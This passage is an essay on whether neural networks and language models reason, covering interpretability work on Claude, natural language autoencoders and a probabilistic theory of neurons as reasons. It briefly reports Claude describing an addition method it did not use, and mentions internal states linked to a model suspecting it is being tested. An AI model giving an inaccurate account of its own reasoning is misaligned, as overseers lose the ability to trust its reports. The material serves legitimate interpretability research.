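A probe that adds the two numbers and outputs "true" when the sum is positive gets the first two sentences right but does no better than chance on the others. A probe that uses only the general direction gets all four right. Training on sentences without "not" does not favor the second probe, because the two numbers always agree in those sentences.

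Use is the hardest requirement to test. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, and changed the activations that seemed to encode truth into those that seemed to encode falsity. If a model's answers get systematically worse after such a change, it was probably relying on the original activations. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest looking for effects on other tasks. For example, a model that normally recommends taking an umbrella in the rain might recommend a newspaper after researchers push its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. But what a model does with a belief depends on the rest of its internal state. True beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for informing them, so researchers can't always predict how the model's behaviour will change.

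### How researchers trace an answer

A probe can only find what somebody has thought of looking for. Lindsey and colleagues wanted a method that might also turn up steps nobody had guessed. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, and proceeded as follows:

1. **Build a more readable copy.** Since each unit takes part in many patterns, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the units' work with 30 million features, few of which are active at any one time.
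2. **Label the features.** They looked at passages of text that activate a feature and named it after what the passages had in common.
3. **Draw a graph for one prompt.** An attribution graph shows which features were active and how strongly each one promoted or suppressed others. It also has entries for whatever the copy failed to reproduce, which nobody can interpret.
4. **Simplify it.** They removed features that made little difference to the answer and grouped related ones by hand.
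5. **Test it on the original model.** They suppressed or activated a group of features in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. They had settled the labels and groups before measuring the results.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has one path from Dallas to Texas and another from "capital" to a group of features that promote capital names as output. The two paths meet at "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group became less active, the capital-name group hardly changed, and Claude completed the sentence with other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-name group, Claude completed it with something other than a capital.

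The researchers found the California features for the swap by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swaps with places that were not U.S. states sometimes needed a stronger intervention. This fits the idea that the step is specifically for a state, and that other kinds of place work less well in it.

The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Claude therefore combines a two-step inference with something more like a memorised association. In the swap, the researchers left the Dallas features in place and Claude still answered "Sacramento", so the association was too weak to keep the answer at "Austin". The swap does not measure how much each path contributed without the intervention.

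Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call the Dallas experiment the best available standard for explaining a model's states, but point out that the features belong to the copy. The copy could produce the same outputs as the original model and still work differently inside. The final test reduces this problem because the researchers measured its result in the original model, where predictions from a misleading copy would tend to fail.

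The labels also simplify what the features respond to. One of the Texas features responds especially to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with this prompt. Methods for finding features can also divide the same activations into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on their settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that one of these divisions must be the true one. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and the best division of a network may likewise depend on what researchers want to explain. If so, "Claude used the fact that Dallas is in Texas" can be a correct description even though a finer one exists.

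Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these explanations capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. So when the method finds no intermediate conclusion, the model may still have reached one.

### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path approximates the sum as near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

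When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That is a good justification of 95, but the graph shows no sign that Claude used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Anna's brother was in a similar position when he cited Sunday as his reason for thinking the shop was shut.

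The states that Claude did use also support the answer. Neither "near 92" nor "ends in 5" justifies 95 on its own, but together they do if the estimate is close enough. So a system's explanation of how it reached an answer can be false even when its intermediate states contain a different, reasonable argument for that answer.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. For example, it is active when Claude predicts the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. One internal state therefore helps cause a family of correct answers, which is what Davies required for tacit knowledge.

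A model can also compute a result without outputting it. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", Claude activates features for 4 + 5 that by default push it towards saying "9". Other features indicate that there is more to calculate, and Claude uses the 9 to reach 27. This is a clear case of an intermediate conclusion, because the model works out a result and then uses it in a later step.

### Understanding in degrees

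In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose three levels of understanding, each consisting in grasping a different kind of connection.

At the lowest level, a model has concepts, each of which connects the many ways one thing can appear. One example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers at Anthropic tested whether it was sensitive to the bridge, specific to it and able to change the model's output. The feature responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. Only the bridge produced its strongest activations, which rules out "famous landmark" as its meaning. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge, and answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked which food at McDonald's has the most calories.

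At the next level, a model connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changing situations. At the highest level, it replaces a collection of facts with a principle that unites them. Neel Nanda and colleagues found an example in a network they had trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised its examples. With further training, it learned to place numbers on a circle and add them by moving round it, which let it solve problems that were not in its training data. In some networks, measures of internal complexity fall during this change, as one would expect if a short rule had replaced a long list.

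Beckmann and Queloz think that even a model at the highest level understands things very differently from a person, because it runs several mechanisms in parallel. Claude's shortcut from Dallas to Austin is one example. When Claude is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, its answer also comes partly from a reason and partly from a mere cause. One path depends on Jordan. Another promotes naming a sport whenever the word "sport" appears, and it would favour "basketball" to some extent whoever the question was about, so it doesn't support the answer.

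### From concepts to propositions

The labels on an attribution graph are mostly words such as "Texas" and "capital", which do not state claims. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers need to find propositions as well as concepts. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition. A system that represents a war might believe that one has broken out, want one to break out, or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

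This is a problem for the Dallas case. In the symbolic derivation, the expression in(Dallas, Texas) stated that Dallas is in Texas. In Claude, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, but nobody has identified a further pattern that means Dallas is in Texas. One can say that the Texas features fill the role of "the state containing Dallas", so that activating them amounts to judging that this state is Texas. Alternatively, the fact may lie only in the connection between the two groups of features, in which case it works more like one of MYCIN's rules than like a premise.

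Chalmers counts both lasting beliefs held in the weights and active judgements as propositional attitudes. He also introduces "generalized propositional attitudes" so that researchers can avoid arguing about whether a machine has a mind. A thermostat has such attitudes, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. What a system represents doesn't need to be divided up like a sentence, since a map in a mouse's brain can also be right or wrong about where things are.

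His central proposal is thought logging, a system that would record an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. The log would list what the system judged, what it aimed at and what it merely supposed. He regards this as a long-term project on which researchers could make partial progress. The project is a version of a problem the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, when he asked how someone who knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believed, wanted and meant. Donald Davidson had posed the problem a year earlier, but the interpreter he imagined could observe only behaviour.

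### Activations turned into sentences

Over the next two years, researchers developed methods that produce output much like the entries in such a log. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. In one demonstration, an oracle revealed a word that the other model was keeping secret. But an oracle might use the activations to reconstruct the other model's input text, then answer from that text. Othello-GPT's probes had raised the same suspicion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this possibility makes such systems hard to evaluate.

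Oracles also need training questions to which researchers already know the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with a pair of models. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation pattern into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and tries to recover the pattern. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor gets close. The researchers measure success as

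1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean pattern)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure does not require the paragraphs to be true, or even to be in English. They are readable because the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries of text and then penalised it for straying too far from that style.

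Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for "rabbit" at the end of this line, before writing the next. The verbaliser's account of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, also mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente's team changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the account, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting patterns to Opus's activations. When the addition was strong enough, the rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

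The method has also led researchers to faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The paragraphs suggested that the model was treating these users as native Russian speakers, and the researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

However, the paragraphs often contain false details. The verbaliser may wrongly report, for example, that a passage about a royal dynasty mentions a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on recurring themes than on single statements, and check their conclusions by other means. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious and says that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

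Šekrst and Geld argue that good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies a pattern, which it can do without being true. A taxi driver can take someone to "the haunted house on Mill Lane" even though no house is haunted. They apply this to reports that Claude suspects it is being tested. Such reports are more frequent in tests than in ordinary use, and they become rarer when researchers make a test more realistic, so some internal state tracks the difference. But a state that responded to artificial wording, or to the format of typical tests, would behave the same way without being a belief about being tested.

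Further training doesn't reliably improve the descriptions. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training they became more useful for predicting what a model would do, but also included more unsupported details. Chen slowed this increase by rewarding descriptions for capturing the whole range of patterns they could fit, instead of a single one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on tasks closer to asking for a model's reasons, including whether a hint in the prompt had misled it. All their measures improved early in training, but some got worse if it went on too long. They reduced the number of false claims and improved the results, partly by using several layers of the network at once.

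### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede think methods like these are too fragile to show what a model believes unless researchers also study its behaviour in many settings. They point out that the results depend on the concepts researchers bring. For example, describing an Othello board in terms of black and white gives very different results from describing it in terms of whose turn it is.

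Friedman and Duede's main argument uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a proposition and accepting it. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and plan the case around it, without believing it. Both states guide what a person does, extend over many subjects and have to be fairly consistent, so a state in a language model could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements and still be only an acceptance. To tell them apart in a person, we vary the situation. A belief changes with the evidence and otherwise stays much the same across contexts, while an acceptance depends on what is at stake. Outside the case, for example, the lawyer might refuse to lend her client money. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones could detect this difference.

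Williams and colleagues want to combine work on the insides of models with severe tests of behaviour, not abandon it. The contrast between the two is less sharp than their title suggests. As they observe, researchers who change an internal state and watch what the model does are already studying behaviour. They would like these researchers to do more of it, by mapping where a model's abilities break down and looking for errors typical of one method rather than another.

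An accepted proposition can be a motivating reason. A lawyer can reason from her client's innocence when she decides which witnesses to call, whatever she privately believes. The objection therefore weakens the claim that Claude believes Dallas is in Texas more than the claim that Claude reasoned from it. Swapping Texas with California worked when the prompt was a bare statement of fact. Repeating the swap in a quiz, a tax form and a novel set in an imaginary America would help show whether Claude believes Dallas is in Texas or only accepts it when the prompt calls for real geography.

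## A mathematical account of neurons as reasons

Researchers who trace an answer through a language model can measure what a pattern causes, but they rely on its label to judge whether it supports the answer. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) propose a way to measure support too. They treat every neuron as a reason that speaks for some propositions and against others, and they calculate how strongly it does so. Their formulas define "speaks for" as a technical term. The method only requires running the network on a sample of inputs, whereas Lindsey and colleagues first had to train a second network.

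### Reasons as forces

The mathematics comes from Hannes Leitgeb's work on people's reasons for belief. *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons* (Leitgeb, 2026) treats these reasons as facts that support a belief with a numerical strength. Black clouds might be a strong reason to expect rain, and a weather forecast a weaker one. Leitgeb compares reasons to forces, which add up when they act together.

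Under one of his axioms, if one fact speaks directly for B with strength β and another speaks directly for C with strength γ, the two together speak directly for "B and C" with strength β + γ, as long as B and C can both be true. Another axiom ties the strength of a reason to the change it should make in the odds of a proposition (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false).

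A fact can also support a belief indirectly. Someone who thinks tonight's party depends on good weather can take clouds as a reason to believe the hosts will cancel it. The strength of this reason depends on what the person already believes. Hornischer and Leitgeb calculate this indirect kind of strength for neurons.

### From activations to strengths

They apply the theory to a network as follows:

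1. A possible world is a situation in which someone could use the network. In practice it is a sample input with its correct label, such as an image of a handwritten 3 and the label "3".
2. A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. "The image shows a 3" is the set of all sample images with the label "3".
3. The prior, b, gives each world a probability before anyone takes the neuron into account.
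4. The neuron's reasons vector, r, is the list of its activations, one for each world.
5. To update the prior, multiply the probability of each world by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the neuron's activation there. Then divide by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.
6. The strength with which the neuron speaks for a proposition A is

½ ln(new odds of A / old odds of A)

A negative strength means that the neuron is a reason against A. The factor of ½ makes the strength exactly 1 for a neuron whose activation is 1 wherever A is true and −1 everywhere else, since such a neuron multiplies the odds of A by e².

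Suppose the sample consists of four equally likely photographs, and a neuron has activations of 2, 1, −1 and −2:

| World | Old probability | Activation | e to that power | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁: black cat | 0.25 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.696 |
| w₂: white cat | 0.25 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.256 |
| w₃: black dog | 0.25 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.035 |
| w₄: white dog | 0.25 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.013 |

"The animal is a cat" is the set {w₁, w₂}. Its old odds were 1, and its new odds are (7.389 + 2.718) / (0.368 + 0.135), or about 20.09. Half the natural logarithm of 20.09 gives a strength of 1.5. "The animal is black" is the set {w₁, w₃}, whose new odds are (7.389 + 0.368) / (2.718 + 0.135), or about 2.72, which gives a strength of 0.5. The neuron is therefore a reason for both propositions, and a stronger one for the first.

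This is useful because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. Hornischer and Leitgeb can describe such a neuron without deciding which concept it stands for. But under their formula, a neuron can very easily be a reason for several propositions. The neuron in the example is also a reason for "The animal is a black cat or a white dog", with a strength of about 0.45. Whenever a neuron is a reason against a proposition, it is an equally strong reason for the negation, so it can be a reason for up to half of all the propositions that can be formed from the sample. With 1,024 images, half is a 308-digit number. The fact that a neuron is a reason for two propositions therefore doesn't show that it detects two things.

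### Adding neurons together

Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding the neurons' reasons vectors. This resembles the weighted sum each unit computes. In the theory's terms, the weights strengthen, weaken or reverse the incoming reasons, and the unit combines them. The unit then applies its function f, which is not one of the theory's operations.

However, the plain sum leaves out the weights. For example, a second neuron might have activations of −2, −1, 1 and 2 for the four photographs. On its own, it also supports "a black cat or a white dog" with a strength of 0.45. Its activations and the first neuron's sum to 0 for every photograph, so together the two neurons support nothing. But if the next layer gives the second neuron a weight of −1, the two reinforce each other.

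Overlapping reasons cause another difficulty. Two newspapers that print the same agency report give a reader little more reason to believe it than one does. Leitgeb adds direct reasons only when they do not overlap. Neurons in one layer receive the same inputs and often carry much of the same information, so adding them can count that information several times.

### Horty's default rules

The philosopher John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) sets out a symbolic theory in which reasons compete instead of adding up. Nair and Horty (2015), in *The logic of reasons*, describe someone who believes raccoons have been in the backyard because something broke into the garbage and left tracks like raccoon prints. In Horty's theory, a default rule links such a premise to a conclusion that normally follows. When the premise holds, it triggers the rule and is then a reason for the conclusion.

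Clancey's case of the seven-year-old with a dangerous infection needs two rules:

- Rule 1: the patient is under eight → do not give tetracycline.
- Rule 2: the infection may kill the patient, and tetracycline is the drug most likely to save her → give tetracycline.

Both premises hold, so both rules apply, and they conflict. If Rule 2 ranks higher, it defeats Rule 1 without anyone having to assign a number to either reason, and the doctor should give the drug. The girl's age is still a reason against giving it, but a defeated one.

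Horty's theory also allows a reason to be excluded without a contrary reason. If a wall looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on the wall should stop relying on how it looks, but has no new evidence that it is white. A sum of vectors can record that the first reason no longer has any force, but not whether that is because of the lamp or because a witness said the wall was white.

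Adding the strengths of reasons works well in some cases that are hard to handle with a simple ranking. Black clouds and a falling barometer might together outweigh a forecast of sunshine that would defeat either alone, and a default theory needs a further rule for the combination. Someone also has to write and rank the rules, as the specialists did for MYCIN, whereas Hornischer and Leitgeb derive the strengths of reasons from measurements on a network without hand-written rules.

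### Changing the answer about a digit

Hornischer and Leitgeb tested their method on LeNet, a classic image-recognition network, which they trained to over 99% accuracy on handwritten digits. They used 1,024 test images as the possible worlds, all equally probable. Each of the ten output neurons was a strong reason for its own digit and against the others. Strengths were low in the early layers and higher in the later ones, where one neuron was a reason for "The image shows a 3" with a strength of 2.36. When they retrained the network from different starting weights, different hidden neurons were reasons for 3.

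They then intervened on the 128-neuron last hidden layer. To move the network away from a digit, they gave it an image of that digit and found the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit. They replaced each neuron's activation, a, with m − 3a, where m is its average activation. For example, a neuron with an average of 0.5 and a current activation of −2 would be set to 6.5. For every digit except 1, the network gave a different answer 100% of the time.

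To move the network towards a digit, they showed it images of other digits and set the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the target, this time to m − 5a. The network switched to the target about 60% of the time for every digit except 3, 4 and 9. This is better evidence for their account, because severe damage to the layer could easily make the network give some other answer, but a random switch to one of the nine other digits would produce the target only 11% of the time.

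They also checked whether the network's reasons match the world. Images of the same digit produce similar activation patterns in the last hidden layer, where they form clear clusters that are absent in the first layer. But almost any network that classifies digits this accurately would show such clusters just before its output, whether or not its neurons are reasons.

### Training for better reasons

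If strengths measure how good a network's reasons are, training should be able to improve them. The usual training compares the output neurons with one another on a single image: for an image of a 3, the neuron for 3 should have the highest activation. Hornischer and Leitgeb added a penalty that compares each output neuron with itself across many images. The neuron for 3 should be more active for images of 3s than for images of other digits, and the penalty falls as that neuron's strength for "The image shows a 3" rises.

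The network trained this way was about as accurate on ordinary images as a copy trained without the penalty (99.12% against 99.11%), but interventions towards a digit now succeeded between 60% and 80% of the time for all ten digits. It also did better when Hornischer and Leitgeb attacked both networks by changing the pixels slightly in the directions most likely to cause errors. With changes of up to 0.15, it was right 78.6% of the time, against 69.9% for the copy. With changes of up to 0.25, the figures were 44.6% and 27.1%.

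A second version of the training used a penalty that fell as each output neuron's reasons vector came closer to the ideal one, which is 1 wherever the proposition is true and −1 elsewhere. Interventions towards a digit then succeeded well over 90% of the time for every digit except 2, and the clusters became clearer. By these measures, the second network had better reasons than the first, but it resisted attacks no better than an ordinary network. The first network's added resistance may therefore come from some effect of its penalty other than better reasons.

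A similar penalty can target fairness. Hornischer and Leitgeb trained networks to predict from census data whether people in Alabama earned more than a threshold, and penalised any difference between men and women in how strongly the output neuron supported predicting a high income. At a threshold of $25,000, the difference shrank and performance stayed the same. At $50,000, there was no such difference, but the penalised networks improved on a standard measure of whether both groups receive favourable predictions at similar rates.

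### Sentiment in a language model

Hornischer and Leitgeb applied the same method to text. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, 1,024 excerpts from film reviews and asked it about the sentiment of each. The prompts were the possible worlds. A separate program that scores sentiment picked out the 25 most positive and 25 most negative excerpts, and these two sets were the propositions. The 896 numbers that the model passes from each layer to the next served as the neurons.

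They tested the results on 500 new excerpts, which the model classified as positive or negative with 91.2% accuracy. For excerpts the model had correctly classified as positive, they reversed the five neurons that most strongly supported that classification, using m − 5a, and set the five that most strongly opposed it to their averages. This changed the model's answer to "negative" 97.9% of the time. The corresponding change for excerpts it had correctly classified as negative, using m − 7a, flipped 98.6% of the answers.

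These percentages are higher than for digits, but with only two possible answers, any change that stops the model from giving one is likely to produce the other. Success in both directions is more informative, because a disturbance that always favoured the same answer would have succeeded in only one. Hornischer and Leitgeb do not report the effect of changing ten randomly chosen neurons by the same amount. They also made the changes in the last layer, just before the output. The neurons there clearly affect the answer, but they may encode a result the model has already computed instead of a step in computing it.

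They also intervened while the model wrote about the film *Titanic*. When they pushed it towards positivity, it called the film "one of cinema's greatest achievements". The sample from a push towards negativity was rambling and noncommittal rather than hostile, though the average negativity score over 100 attempts rose.

Leitgeb's *Curriculum Vitae and List of Publications* (2026) lists a forthcoming article that simplifies the theory of reasons, but no second study that applies it to neural networks. Other researchers also aim to interpret single neurons efficiently. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) and *ConceptTracer* (2026) use information theory to score how strongly and how selectively a neuron responds to a concept chosen in advance. Neither claims that the neurons are reasons.

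### Activations the network never produces

All these interventions set neurons to values they may never have in ordinary use. If a neuron's average is 0 and it is currently one standard deviation above that, m − 5a puts it five standard deviations below. Values that are normal individually can also be abnormal together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose the natural states of two neurons all lie within a circle of radius 5 around zero. The states (4, 1) and (1, 4) are both inside the circle, but combining the first value of (4, 1) with the second value of (1, 4) gives (4, 4), which is outside it.

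Such a state can trigger processes that no ordinary input would. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the models that score AI outputs during training, therefore measures how far a changed activation is from the normal range and flags large effects that depend on abnormal activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead changes activations only along paths through natural states. One could repeat the digit experiment this way, moving the hidden layer gradually from a state typical of 7s to one typical of 3s.

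### Thermometers, units and priors

The account assigns a strength to anything that correlates with a proposition, and that strength depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a thermometer reads 2, 1, −1 and −2 degrees Celsius on four mornings, and a nearby pond is frozen on the last two. These readings equal the activations in the photograph example, so the thermometer speaks for "The pond is not frozen" with a strength of 1.5. In Fahrenheit, the readings are 35.6, 33.8, 30.2 and 28.4, and the strength is 2.7.

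Both problems affect neurons. If every weight leading out of a neuron is zero, the neuron can't influence the output, but its reasons vector may still strongly support a digit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a similar problem in neuroscience. Researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. They add that in artificial networks, how selectively a unit responds is often a poor guide to its importance.

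Many networks, including this version of LeNet, have hidden neurons that turn negative sums into zero. If the weights and bias that feed such a neuron are doubled and the weights that lead out of it are halved, the network's outputs stay the same, but the neuron's activations double. In the photograph example, its strength for "cat" would go from 1.5 to 3. So a strength of 2.36 does not measure how much a neuron contributes to an answer.

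Changing the prior can even turn a reason for a statement into a reason against it. If the four photographs have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, "The animal is black" still starts at 50%. Its new odds are (0.1 × 7.389 + 0.4 × 0.368) / (0.4 × 2.718 + 0.1 × 0.135), or about 0.80, so the neuron is now a reason against it, with a strength of 0.11. The neuron had been a reason for "black" mainly because of the black cat, and black cats are now rare. Hornischer and Leitgeb could reply that all evidence depends on background probabilities, and that the sample should resemble what the network meets in use. They found the same general pattern whether they used training images or new ones. Still, the interpreter chooses the sample and the prior. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) makes a comparable choice explicit by defining a network as satisfying a set of logical statements only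 under a particular mapping from its states to sets of possible worlds.

It is also questionable whether every increase in probability should be called a reason. Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, uses probability theory to represent the strength of reasons, and *Nair on adding up reasons* objects with the example of a coin biased 60 to 40 towards heads. On Leitgeb's measure, the bias is a reason for heads with a strength of about 0.2, but it would be unreasonable to believe on that basis that the coin will land heads. The objection has less force against Leitgeb, who treats belief as a matter of degree. It matters more for a network that has to give one answer, since many of its neurons may count as reasons for digits it rightly rejects.

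### For the network or for an observer?

Leitgeb takes reasons to be facts. The fact that a thermometer reads −2 is a good reason for whoever reads it to believe that the pond is frozen, but not a reason for the thermometer, which has no beliefs. Similarly, a researcher who knows a neuron's reasons vector and sees that the neuron is very active may have good evidence that the image shows a 3, but that doesn't make the neuron's activity the network's reason for answering "3".

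Hornischer and Leitgeb's definition of strength suggests that it measures a reason for an observer rather than for the network. It compares a neuron's activations across 1,024 images, but the network processes each image separately and never calculates the updated probabilities. The strength is also the same for every image, so a neuron that counts as a reason for 3 with a strength of 2.36 does so even when the network correctly identifies a 7 and the neuron is barely active. The network's reason for a particular answer would have to involve the neuron's activation for that image, which is a single entry in the vector of activations.

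The best reply is that the later layers act as the thermometer's reader. A thermometer connected to a heater affects the room without anyone reading it. If raising a neuron's activation makes the network more likely to answer "3", the network responds to the neuron as it should respond to evidence of a 3. This comes close to Sylvan's modest account of treating something like a reason. The observer chooses the worlds and the prior, but the direction in which the output moves doesn't depend on those choices.

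This reply depends on the interventions, and the digit experiment gives it some support. Hu and colleagues warn, however, that showing that a part matters does not show what it does. Briefly silencing one brain region stops zebra finches from singing because the sudden change also disrupts other regions, but the birds recover their song after permanent damage to the same region. A more specific test would raise one hidden neuron's activation slightly, within its normal range, and measure the probabilities of all ten digits. If the neuron is a strong reason for 3, a weak reason for 8 and a reason against 1, the probability of 3 should rise most, that of 8 should rise a little, and that of 1 should fall.

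## What makes a conclusion rest on a reason

A state inside a machine can mean something relevant to a conclusion and help produce it without being a reason on which the conclusion rests. The program that printed "Austin" because a line was eighteen characters long was an artificial example, but philosophers have found more natural ones in human action and thought. They disagree about what is missing in these cases. Some think a reason has to cause the conclusion in the right way, while others think the thinker has to recognise that the reason supports the conclusion.

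### Reasons that cause in the wrong way

Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in Davidson, 2001) holds that someone who acts for a reason favours actions of some kind and believes that his action is of that kind. Davidson calls this pair of attitudes the agent's primary reason, and argues that it causes the action. A primary reason explains an action only under certain descriptions. If a man flips a switch because he wants light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler, flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are the same action, but his wish for light is his reason for flipping the switch, not for alerting the prowler.

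Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hand loosens. His want and his belief gave him a reason to let go, and they caused his hand to loosen, but he didn't let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Philosophers call this kind of route from attitudes to outcome a deviant causal chain.

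Other deviant chains run through the outside world. In an example Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong proposed that events must roughly follow the agent's plan. This rules out the stampede, since the man planned to kill with the bullet, but it doesn't help with the climber, whose chain goes wrong inside his head. Requiring that the climber's belief and want first produce a further want to loosen his hold doesn't help either, because that could unnerve him too. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causation. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends Davidson's pessimism and considers the problem endemic to causal theories of action.

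One belief can also cause another without being the reason for it. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) borrows an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt and leads him to believe that his shirt is stained. He hasn't inferred the stain from Aline's presence. Inference can be missing even when one thought leads directly to another. Boghossian also describes a habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and is immediately struck by how much suffering there is in the world, but hasn't inferred the second thought from the first.

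A network could also contain a deviant chain. Its Texas pattern might disrupt the later layers so badly that they output "Austin" by default. Deleting the pattern would then change the answer, even though the answer did not depend on what the pattern meant. Replacing it with other states' patterns is a better test, since disruption alone is unlikely to produce the right capital for each state. The climber would fail a similar test. If he had believed that he could free himself only by tightening his grip, which would work a clamp that took the weight, his nerves would still have loosened his hand.

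This test rules out the best-known deviant causal chains, but it doesn't define the right kind of causation. Someone who could read the climber's mind and control his muscles from a distance could make his hand do whatever his beliefs gave him reason to do. The movement would vary with the content of his beliefs, but it would hardly be his own action.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

Perhaps the depressive lacks a further belief, that his having fun supports a conclusion about suffering, and would be inferring if he had it. A story by Lewis Carroll, the logician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, shows why adding such a belief as another premise doesn't work. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Carroll, 1895), the two characters discuss an argument from Euclid:

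- (A) If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to the same third line.
- (Z) Those two sides are therefore equal to one another.

The conversation then goes as follows:

1. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z must be true if they are. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z.
2. Achilles asks him to accept the missing link, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes it in his notebook.
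3. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but asks why he must accept Z. Achilles replies that it follows from them.
4. The Tortoise points out that this is another hypothetical, D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He accepts D as well, and still doesn't accept Z.
5. Before he will accept Z, he wants E, which says that A, B, C and D together are enough. Months later the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

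The usual moral is that a rule of inference cannot always be one more premise. Anyone who reasons must at some point move from the premises to the conclusion without first stating that the move is allowed.

The computer has to run some part of any symbolic program without consulting it as a premise. If we delete the code that matches and substitutes expressions in the Dallas program, its two facts and its rule will produce nothing. Adding a sentence permitting the program to write a rule's conclusion whenever the rule's conditions match stored facts wouldn't help, because no code would act on the sentence. Programmers can still choose how much of the rest to store as sentences. MYCIN's medical rules were data that the rest of the program read, and McCarthy wanted to store heuristics in the same way.

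Likewise, a neural network need not contain a statement that Texas supports "Austin", because multiplying activations by weights can take the network from Texas to "Austin". If the lack of such a statement showed that networks don't reason, it would also show that a program running modus ponens doesn't reason.

The two machines may still work differently. The Dallas program applies the same code to any names that fit its rule, while a network may have learned a connection that works only for Texas and Austin. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, imagine a system with a built-in routine that goes from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet". The routine follows a rule, but not a logical one, because it applies only to rain and streets. On their account, the transition is therefore not an inference.

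### Must the thinker see the support?

Boghossian's condition requires a reasoner to take her premises to support her conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because she takes them to support it. Someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet sees the rain as supporting her conclusion. The depressive doesn't see his fun as supporting any conclusion about suffering.

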